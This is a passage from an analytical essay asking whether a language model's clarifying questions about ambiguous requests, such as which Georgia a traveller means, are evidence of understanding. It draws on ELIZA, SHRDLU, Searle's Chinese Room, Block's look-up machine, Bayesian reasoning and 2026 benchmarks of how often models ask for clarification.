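The limit is severe. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so that anything a model retained had to be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the same rate, it could store

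8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits

or about one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. One bit is enough to record the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The largest models in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the model to have room for everything. So when Marcus, in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, writes that a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet", it can't be literally true.

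Models do memorise some text, however. Marcus points out that in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* listed about a hundred cases of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from short prompts. The argument depends on which things a model stores, and the evidence on that is less helpful to Søgaard. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models on facts about companies and found that they memorised frequent facts better than rare ones. They estimate that storing all the roughly 15 billion facts in the database Wikidata would take a model with a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

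So rare facts are the most likely to be lost, but "Georgia" is one of the best-known ambiguous place names in English. Someone has very probably written "The country or the state?" on a web page, and a model may well have stored it. We can therefore learn little about this case from the memory limit. The limit is more relevant to two villages that share a name, and still more to an ambiguity the user just created. Suppose someone writes, "I have two friends called Ana, one in Porto and one in Lima. Book me a flight to visit Ana." A model that replies "Porto or Lima?" can't have stored that answer with the question, unless someone with the same two friends had written about them.

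The argument fails if the model copied a whole stored reply. But if it used the stored fact that Georgia is both a country and a US state, it did what people do, and having learned this fact at school doesn't stop a person from understanding the name.

Another objection to Søgaard's step from guessing to semantics is that a model could compress its training text into rules that fall short of meaning. One such rule might be "If two places share the destination's name, offer a large city in each." But to apply this rule to unfamiliar names, a model would have to recognise which names refer to two places and which cities are in each, and that is most of what "some comprehension" means in this case.

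### Stock questions and borrowed ones

An open question such as "Could you give me more details?" works like "Huh?" in conversation, and premise 1 excludes it because it offers no readings. "Economy or business class?" is a harder case because it offers two specific choices, and the difference matters to most travellers. But it would suit almost any flight request, including one in which "Georgia" was illegible. So a set of choices is evidence of comprehension only for the words that the choices depend on.

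Another criticism is that models learn to offer choices from the clarifying exchanges in their training text, which are probably common. People clarify constantly in speech, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users of the discussion site widely initiate repairs but often leave them unfinished. As the previous section mentioned, Kuhn and colleagues suspected that such exchanges were rare in GPT-3's training data. Both claims could be true if people often ask each other for clarification on forums but rarely do so in the kind of question-and-answer text that chatbots imitate.

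A system doesn't need examples of clarifying questions to produce useful ones. White, Poesia and colleagues (2021), in *Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples*, built a system that asks yes-or-no questions in a picture-based game of twenty questions. They started from software that writes captions for images and had the system choose questions by their expected information gain. The questions helped it succeed with both human and simulated partners. But White and colleagues built the goal of gaining information into the system, so this doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot comes to ask clarifying questions.

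A better reply is that people also learn this skill from examples. A child picks up "Which one?" from hearing others say it, and nobody concludes from this that the child doesn't understand the question. The child shows understanding by using the question in situations unlike those where they heard it.

### Three tests

If a model's choices come from what the words mean, they should change when the meaning of the request changes and stay the same when it changes in irrelevant ways. One test is to replace a word or two and see what happens to the choices:

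| Request | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon | Offers Tbilisi and Atlanta |
| Find me a direct flight to Georgia soon | Offers the same two cities |
| Find me a cheap flight to Birmingham soon | Offers England and Alabama |
| Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon soon | Doesn't ask which Lisbon |
| Find me a cheap font like Georgia soon | Offers no places |

A stock question would be the same in every row, and a stored reply triggered by the word "Georgia" would also appear in response to the font request. Testers should also use obscure and invented names, because a model might have memorised the right replies for all the places in the table.

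Another test is whether the model stops offering choices when the context shows which place is meant. If the traveller has already written "I want to hike in the Caucasus", a model that uses the meaning of the request has no reason to ask. For comparison, testers need a context that mentions one of the places without showing which is meant, such as "My colleague flew to Tbilisi last year." A model that stops asking whenever it sees "Tbilisi" will wrongly fail to ask here. This test is informative only for models that ask when the context is missing, because a model instructed never to ask questions would ask in none of these cases, whether or not it understood the request.

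A third test is whether the model uses the answer correctly. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) has a suitable design. A model sees three colour grids and a speaker's description of one of them. In one condition, it has to pick the grid from the description alone. In another, its prompt also contains a clarifying question and the speaker's answer. A model that can use the answer should pick the right grid more often in the second condition. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

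For the flight request, a user's reply of "Tbilisi" would be too easy a test, because the model could search for flights by copying the word. "The one that used to be in the Soviet Union" is harder, because to respond with fares to Tbilisi, the model has to connect the description to one of the two cities it offered, using a fact that was in neither the request nor its own question.

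## The objection that behaviour does not establish understanding

Programs far simpler than any language model have produced sensible clarifying questions since the 1960s. If they did so without understanding anything, the question "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" can't by itself prove that a language model understood a request about Georgia. But these programs worked in different ways, and some of them may have understood something.

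### Programs that asked good questions

ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychiatrist. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), explains how it worked. The program searched each message for keywords from a ranked list and gave a ready-made reply to the highest one it found. If someone typed "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" could trigger the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" It also swapped pronouns, turning "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" When it found no keyword, it went back to an earlier sentence containing "my" or used a stock remark. The program takes only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private.

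"Who in particular are you thinking of?" is a good question, because people rarely mean "everybody" literally. It would suggest that a human listener had followed the rest of the sentence, but it isn't evidence that ELIZA had, since "Everybody knows that water is wet" could have triggered the same reply. On almost any account, ELIZA understood nothing here, because it had no information about what "everybody" means and could only search the user's answer for more keywords.

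Many booking assistants work by slot filling. The developer lists the details that a booking needs, such as the destination and the date, and the program asks for whichever field is still empty. If "Georgia" matches both a country and a US state in its table of places, a rule can make it display both as choices. Unlike ELIZA, it stores the answer and uses it to search for flights. But a simple slot filler ignores every word that doesn't fill a field, so it might book Georgia for someone who wrote "anywhere but Georgia". On an ability-based account, it has a real but very narrow ability to handle the place names in its table, which is hardly enough to count as understanding requests.

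### SHRDLU's menu

The disputed case is SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It conversed in English about toy blocks that a simulated robot arm could move around a table. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a dialogue in which the user asks how many things are on top of green cubes. SHRDLU replies that it isn't sure what "on top of" means and offers two numbered readings, "directly on the surface" and "anywhere on top of".

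In the copy of the dialogue in Cardiff University's *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the user types 2 and SHRDLU answers that there are three. The first reading would have given two, because a red pyramid and a small red cube stood on one of the green cubes, and a green pyramid stood on the small red cube.

Winograd explains that he had stored both paraphrases in the dictionary entry for "on", so SHRDLU did not work out the two readings itself. But the program did determine when to show them. One line earlier, the user had told it to put the littlest pyramid "on top of" the small cube, and it complied without asking because the context made the meaning clear. It also resolved ambiguous grammar by checking the scene. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a blue pyramid already on a block, but there was none, so SHRDLU put the blue pyramid on the block that was in the box. Winograd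 (1971) describes the program in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* as asking for clarification when context and physical knowledge were not enough.

SHRDLU could do this because it kept a list of facts, such as which block supported which, and turned each sentence into a small program to run on that list. "A red cube which supports a pyramid" became a search for a red block with equal sides that supported a pyramid. "Clear off" became a procedure that checked whether anything was on the object, got rid of it if so, and checked again. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU reported that there were none on the table, and built one when told to.

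Within its tiny world, SHRDLU showed some of the behaviour a good comprehension test would measure. It stopped asking when the context settled the matter, and it used the user's answer correctly. Cardiff University's page quotes an admirer who said that it "really understands this world".

SHRDLU could do nothing outside its world of blocks. It would have stopped at the first word missing from its vocabulary in the request for a flight to Georgia. Even its knowledge of blocks had odd gaps. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table and it couldn't inspect its own procedures. Winograd warned that the surface appearance of a program's output can be deceptive, and thought that SHRDLU's rules covered only a tiny part of the knowledge people use to interpret each other.

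The claim that a program understands nothing is harder to defend for SHRDLU than for ELIZA. SHRDLU used an internal model of the blocks to interpret sentences, so someone who holds an internal-model account can credit it with a narrow grasp of "on top of". The phrase also had some meaning for SHRDLU on inferential semantics, because the program could infer what was on top of what. Anyone who says that SHRDLU understood nothing must think that understanding requires something such a program can't have. John Searle thought so, and said that his argument applied to both SHRDLU and ELIZA.

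### The Chinese Room

Searle's main target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't say so. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

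Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese characters only by their shapes, and tell him which ones to pass out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming characters are stories and questions, and he is passing out answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out as follows:

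1. A person can carry out by hand any program that a computer can run.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out a program for answering questions in Chinese, and give perfect answers, without understanding a word of them.
3. A computer running that program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the replies are.

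Searle denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he leaves open whether something made of other materials could understand. If the rules in the Chinese room led him to answer an ambiguous request with two possible readings, he would be offering a clarifying choice without knowing that anyone had asked him for anything.

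The best-known answer is the systems reply. On this view, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. In a letter that the philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle added that "bits of paper" contribute nothing to the powers of the man's brain.

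Dennett objected that this misunderstands the reply, which was never about what the man alone gains from the system. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* quotes a similar point from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy thought Searle was confusing the mental qualities of one process, the man, with those of another process he is carrying out. Similarly, a laptop can simulate an old games console, and what is true of the simulated console need not be true of the laptop.

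Searle anticipated this argument. If there are two subsystems in the man's head, he says, the English one knows that hamburgers are food, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

Searle has not proved his conclusion, because the system as a whole might understand even if the man in the room does not. But the systems reply establishes only that possibility, not that the system does understand.

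The thought experiment also relies on an intuition about a clerk with a rulebook. That intuition is less trustworthy at the scale of real models, because it is hard to judge intuitively what such a large process does or doesn't understand. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion calculations for each token. At one calculation a second, without sleep, the clerk would need about 500 years to produce one token.

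### Whether a language model is like the rulebook

The writer Robert Wright thinks language models have undermined Searle's argument. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he points out that Searle's rulebook turns strings of characters directly into other strings, while a language model first places words on a kind of map of their meanings. He illustrates this with two scales, one for how deadly an animal is and one for how fast. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together.

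Wright takes understanding to mean processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand. He thinks language models have some but not all elements of this, and that nobody can tell whether they have subjective experience. Searle might object that a model's map of meaning only relates words to other words, but Wright points out that many models can now recognise an apple through a phone's camera.

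Searle already answers the point about cameras in his paper. He imagines that some of the characters the man in the room receives come from a robot's television camera, and some of those he sends out move its limbs, though the man doesn't know this. The man still only matches shapes to shapes. He could also do a language model's arithmetic by hand, working out positions on the map without knowing that any of the numbers had to do with tigers. Searle also allowed the rulebook to contain any program, and the story program he was attacking already stored information about restaurants. So Wright has not shown that the argument fails for programs with a map of meanings.

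Wright does show that the picture of a man swapping meaningless shapes is a poor guide to what is inside a language model. How much that matters depends partly on how "semantics" is defined. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, uses "syntax" for all relations among a system's own symbols, including the ones on Wright's map, and keeps "semantics" for relations between the system and the outside world. The two could therefore agree on what a model contains and still disagree about whether to call it semantics.

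### Block's look-up machine

Searle's argument is about all programs. Block uses a single imaginary machine as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Suppose programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense. To settle what counts as a sensible reply, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Applied to understanding, the argument is:

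1. If understanding were simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, any machine with that capacity would understand.
2. The look-up machine has that capacity.
3. The look-up machine understands nothing.
4. So understanding is not simply that capacity, and it depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

In support of the third premise, Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they don't show that the person copying them can play chess. If the look-up machine produced the reply "Tbilisi or Atlanta?", a programmer would have thought of it years before.

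*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects this diagnosis. It argues that what the machine lacks shows in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. Block considers the objection that the machine couldn't discuss recent news, and answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

A more obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Suppose there are only two sensible choices for each word. An exchange of 300 words, which takes a couple of minutes to read aloud, then has

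2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

versions. There are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so even if the machine could store a whole conversation on each atom, it would need about twenty billion universes. Block's own figure is far larger. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, and that is enough for his argument. If understanding were the same thing as the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without understanding, even in a universe large enough to hold the machine. Anyone who says the machine doesn't count because it would need so much storage also concedes Block's point, since storage is a fact about how a system works, not what it says.

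But a real chatbot that keeps giving sensible replies through a long and unusual conversation can't be looking up the whole conversation, because no computer could hold the list. It must be working out at least some of its replies from more general patterns. Block suggests ways of shrinking his machine, such as a smaller vocabulary or some of ELIZA's tricks, but admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

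The same arithmetic makes a single reply less impressive. "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon" has eight words, so two choices for each word give only 256 versions, and a developer could store a reply to every one.

### Judging people and machines

People also judge each other's understanding by behaviour. Alan Turing made this point in 1950 to defend what became known as the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Nobody can directly observe whether a colleague understands Chinese, so it seems unfair to demand more than behavioural evidence from a computer.

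Searle answers the charge that his argument would make other minds unknowable by saying that he is asking what we mean when we say that other people understand, not how we know that they do. He also argues that we credit dogs with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because their bodies are so much like ours. Only the first kind of reason applies to a language model, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, though it is still some evidence.

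A description of a system's low-level process doesn't by itself rule out meaning. Rapaport notes that critics describe language models as stitching words together by probability, but that one could equally describe a human brain as a system for firing neurons. Almost everyone accepts that this firing somehow gives rise to meaning.

Dennett questioned whether there is some further fact behind the behaviour. On his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by asking what a good player would do than by tracing its circuits. Similarly, if we treat a chatbot as unsure which Georgia the traveller means, we can predict that it will stop asking once the traveller mentions the Caucasus. If such predictions keep succeeding where simpler ones fail, Dennett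 sees no reason to withhold the word "understands".

Searle rejects views of this sort in response to McCarthy's claim that even thermostats have beliefs. He argues that the difference between what has a mind and what doesn't can't be "just in the eye of the beholder", or someone could decide to treat hurricanes as having minds. A defender of Dennett can answer that the beholder doesn't decide which predictions come true, and that treating a hurricane as having beliefs doesn't improve a weather forecast. Block's machine is a more serious problem, because treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies perfectly. Dennett's view then seems to imply that the machine understands what people type, which few would accept. But no such machine exists, and for systems that could exist, successful prediction is at least a good sign that the system does more than look up its replies.

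### Evidence that falls short of proof

If the Chinese Room and look-up machine arguments succeed, they show that a system could give all the right replies without understanding. Behaviour could still be evidence of understanding, just as a flushed face can be evidence of a fever without proving it.

Block and Searle both accept that behaviour can be evidence of intelligence or mental states. Block says that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by examining its responses, though these can mislead. Searle goes further, saying that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational and even "irresistible" to credit it with mental states, "as long as we knew nothing more about it". But he thinks we should stop doing so once we learn that a program produced the behaviour.

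How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely a good menu of readings is with comprehension than without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio. In the first row below, the ratio is 2, so even odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. All the numbers are invented:

| Probability of comprehension before | Chance of the menu with comprehension | Chance of the menu without comprehension | Probability of comprehension after |
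|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 14% |

The first two rows have the same menu and the same starting point. Their results differ because, in the second row, a system without understanding is much less likely to produce the menu. In the third row, such a system would produce the menu as often as one that understands, and only then is the menu no evidence at all. Describing a possible system that produces the menu without understanding therefore doesn't show that the menu is worthless as evidence. A critic has to show that such a system would be just as likely to produce it as one that understands.

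Searle's argument affects the starting probability instead. Someone who is certain that no program could produce understanding starts at zero, and no menu can change that. Someone who finds the argument plausible but not conclusive might start at 1%, as in the last row, and should still take a good menu seriously as evidence.

The chance of getting the menu without comprehension depends partly on how novel the request is, which an observer can investigate. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple code. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the message still affects their performance. Success on a familiar request is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than success on a strange one.

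If developers have rewarded a model for offering options whenever a request contains a place name, it will often do so whether or not it has registered that the name is ambiguous. Van Duijn and colleagues also report that some models could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to write one, in ways that no person who could give the definition would. A model that has seen many definitions may be able to recite one without being able to apply it, and a model that has learned the usual form of a clarifying question may similarly ask it at the wrong time or offer the wrong readings. After such training, the fact that a model offers a menu of options is weak evidence of understanding, and most of the evidence comes from whether the particular readings fit the request.

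Ready-made templates make it even more likely that a system can handle a vague request well without understanding it. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's two paraphrases of "on top of", so they are almost no evidence that it could distinguish the phrase's senses. SHRDLU showed them only when the context left the meaning open, which is stronger evidence.

Templates also affect how evidence adds up. With the figures in the first row, each menu doubles the odds of comprehension. Ten menus would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, but only if each menu were an independent test. If a single template produced all ten, the last nine would add no evidence.

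The rule can also lower the probability that a model has comprehension. In the first row, a model with comprehension fails to offer a menu 20% of the time, and one without it 60% of the time, so if a model just lists flights to Atlanta, the probability that it has comprehension drops from 50% to 25%. But if its system prompt forbids questions, it would list the flights with or without comprehension, so the missing menu is no evidence against it.

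## How models handle vague requests when tested

To judge how much a clarifying question reveals about a model, we need to know how often the model asks when a request is unclear and how often it asks when the request is clear. Researchers published several measurements of both in 2026. Older tests mostly measured other abilities. AmbiEnt, from 2023, for example, tested whether models could spell out the different readings of an ambiguous sentence, and GPT-4 often failed. The newer tests also examine whether a model that can spot an unclear request acts on it.

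### Spotting an unclear question and asking about it

Su and Cardie compared the two abilities using their 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous in their broad sense and 425 were clear. Ten models answered the questions. In a separate run, the same models labelled each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. Another model then sorted the answers by whether they included a clarifying question. The ten models, six of them from OpenAI, all date from 2025 or earlier. (The paper's text calls the two Anthropic models Claude 3.5, but one of its tables lists Claude 4.5.)

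Most of the models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. When they had to answer those questions, no model asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time.

The labels are less impressive than they look, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 got 75.5% of the ambiguous questions right but only 48.2% of the clear ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, corrects for a habit of saying "ambiguous":

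(75.5% + 48.2%) / 2 ≈ 62%

A model that labelled questions at random would get 50%. The same calculation gives between 51% and 62% for all ten models. The table shows four of them:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
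| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The models also labelled the test set's more specific rewrites of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 called fewer of these ambiguous than the originals, but the share was still 52.2%, about the same as for the clear questions. This may be partly because the instructions defined a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any question.

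A model can also correctly label a question ambiguous for the wrong reason. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. People often gave this kind of reason for calling a question ambiguous. The models gave it much less often, and were more likely than people to say that several things shared a name. A model that misidentifies the reason could offer the user the wrong choices.

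Su and Cardie describe the overall pattern as "knowing but not showing", though the models' knowledge is patchy, with a balanced accuracy of 62% at best. The models may have asked so rarely partly because their task was to answer each question directly. They asked even less when the prompt included relevant passages from Wikipedia, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable. However, Claude Haiku became more selective with the passages, as its rate of asking fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear questions but only from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones.

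### Missing details and look-alike pieces

Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle task to check whether a model picks the thing the user meant, which trivia questions don't show. A person describes one of 24 pieces, and the model has to place it. The person sees the finished pattern and the model sees the pieces, so neither can solve the puzzle alone. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, mostly by replaying single turns from recorded games.

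To measure a model's uncertainty, researchers separately asked it to give a probability for each piece. These stated probabilities were more realistic than the token probabilities the model used to produce its reply. GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 55%, while its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%.

They then made the instructions vaguer in steps, from one that gave the piece's number, colour, pattern and position to just "Place the next piece." The error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose too. The entropy of their stated probabilities went from 1.29 nats (a nat is like a bit, but based on natural logarithms) to 2.77 nats, which is equivalent to going from an even split among about 3.6 pieces to an even split among 16.

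The models' uncertainty hardly rose when the pieces were easy to confuse. The researchers kept the instruction the same, for example "place the spiral piece", but added similar pieces to the board. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, while each step towards a more confusing board added only 0.05 to 0.19 nats of uncertainty. The models' confidence moved to a different piece instead of spreading across several. With pictures of the board, the piece GPT-4.1 rated most likely changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to one of the look-alikes, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

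"Place the next piece" is underspecified, while "the spiral piece" is ambiguous when the board has several spirals. The ambiguous instruction is closer to "Georgia", and the models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide there. The comparison isn't exact, because telling two spirals apart in a picture depends partly on vision. But accuracy also fell sharply when the models received the board as text.

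In the tests with pictures, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5.5 is the newest of the three, and about a third of the pieces it placed were wrong. When models asked, they nearly always named the piece causing the confusion.

In a second study of how people interpret a model that doesn't ask for clarification, 210 people read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each placement. When they saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones, so the message didn't help them tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong placements to 57%.

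Adding expressions of doubt as well cut the share of wrong placements that people accepted to 36%, but only because the researchers knew the right answers and added doubt where the model was wrong. When they added doubt based on the model's stated uncertainty, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and also accepted fewer of the right ones (60%). The participants were judging recordings, and might have been more careful if they had been playing the game themselves.

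### Tasks in which the model can ask

Models ask questions far more often when developers give them an explicit way to do so. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took long tasks, such as fixing software and handling office files, and deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions to make 285 incomplete versions. The models could use a tool to question a simulated user who knew what was missing.

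Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every task in one set of 100 at least once in three attempts when the instructions were complete. It completed 47 when information was missing, and 78 when information was missing but it could ask the user. So the model could often identify what it lacked and use the answer, which is close to the third test proposed earlier. However, these tasks involve underspecification rather than words with two meanings.

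How often a model asked depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tool in 73% of attempts on that set and in 11% on a set of programming tasks. The rates were 97% and 81% for GPT-5.2, and 50% and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of the incomplete versions, and having the tool didn't improve that, so asking less wasn't always a mistake.

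How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions also depended on what the system prompt said about the user. In 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described someone sitting and waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The model also asked more when the missing information mattered more. It asked about one question per attempt when the information was essential and the user was waiting, and about one in every five attempts when the information was easy to infer and the user was busy.

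Pu and colleagues noticed that vague wording could cause models more trouble than missing information. Models often treated the reference as clear when a file's name was replaced with "the file", but were more likely to detect that something was missing when the reference was deleted altogether.

A model that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask good ones. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored whole conversations in which a simulated user had one particular meaning in mind. A model could ask questions for up to five turns before answering. It got 1 point for identifying the right meaning and lost points for the length of what it wrote and for useless questions. "Regret" in the title is the gap between a model's score and that of a reference strategy, not the expected regret that a person weighs before deciding to ask.

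GPT-4.1 identified the right meaning 79% of the time after an average of 1.2 turns, and scored 0.66. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, did so 74% of the time but took an average of 4.1 turns and scored −4.24. K2-V2, a related model that almost never asked for clarification, was right only 39% of the time. Qwen 3.5 Flash took nearly twice as many turns with a simulated user who gave vague replies as with a cooperative one, and was right slightly less often.

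The same model, GPT-4.1, asked for clarification on about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. Ta and colleagues used only questions whose ambiguity was visible from the wording, and their set-up allowed for a conversation. A model's rate of asking therefore applies to a particular setting and is not a fixed trait. None of these tests covers models released since the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, is among the newest tested.

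### What silence and questions are evidence of

These results contain two gaps, and they affect the argument from asking to understanding in different ways.

Models can recognise an unclear request without asking about it. In the trivia test, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only 0.3%. Even if it would have labelled every question it asked about as ambiguous, it didn't ask about 99.6% of the questions it could recognise as ambiguous. A model that missed the ambiguity would presumably never ask. Not asking therefore lowers the odds that GPT-4.1 recognised the ambiguity by only 0.4%.

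If a model like this lists flights to Atlanta without asking which Georgia the user meant, we learn as little about whether it considered the country as we would if its system prompt had forbidden questions. Finding out requires another test, such as asking the model directly what "Georgia" could mean.

Models can also ask for clarification without having recognised that a question is ambiguous. Claude Haiku asked for it on 4.9% of ambiguous questions and 5.4% of clear ones, so its asking was no sign that a question was ambiguous. Claude Sonnet asked roughly 11 times as often on ambiguous questions as on clear ones, which would make its asking much better evidence of ambiguity. But it asked on only about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one, so the ratio could easily be very different in another sample.

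GPT-5 falls in between. In the puzzle task with pictures, it asked for clarification about twice as often on difficult turns, where the model in the original game had chosen the wrong piece, as on turns where that model had chosen the right one (22.3% versus 11.1%). With a text version of the board, the difference was too small to be reliable.

This second gap weakens the argument more, because the argument starts from the fact that the model asked a question. If a model asks questions almost regardless of the request, most of the evidence has to come from what it asks. The same is true of a model that developers have rewarded for offering options. The studies don't report how often models offered clarifying choices rather than other kinds of question, so the rates above may understate how informative the best replies are.

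### The car wash

Some requests call for an inference instead of a clarifying question. In a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the puzzle on Mastodon had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

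The car wash question is unambiguous but leaves out a fact that most people would supply without noticing, so it tests whether a model can work out what the speaker is trying to do. Some people on social media thought the chatbots should have asked why the person was going to the car wash. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* that this "would get annoying really quickly".

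The software company Opper asked many more models the same question. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported that 42 of the 53 said "walk" on the first try. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right.

The models' explanations show both gaps again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the decisive fact, writing that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar models at first gave the right answer, "drive", without mentioning that fact. They argued that walking burns calories and that producing the extra food would pollute more than the drive.

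Small changes to the prompt also matter. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials when its only instructions were to reason in a structured way. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a real product, it answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials. Seven of those 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of the seven recommended driving. With another product's prompt, it answered "drive" in none of 20 trials.

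### Right answers that don't depend on the reason

A model might answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever it is offered the choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of questions in *The Model Says Walk* to distinguish these explanations. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, so a model that takes into account whether the car is needed should answer "walk".

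They wrote 100 such pairs, changing as little as possible. In one pair, they replaced a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Their measure, selectivity, is how much more often a model chooses the cautious option when the hidden condition applies:

selectivity = P(cautious option | condition applies) − P(cautious option | condition removed)

A model that always says "drive" gets full marks on the car-wash question and a selectivity of 0. The table shows four of the ten models, tested in the versions available in July 2026, and the people who checked the questions:

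| | Cautious option when the condition applies | Cautious option when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
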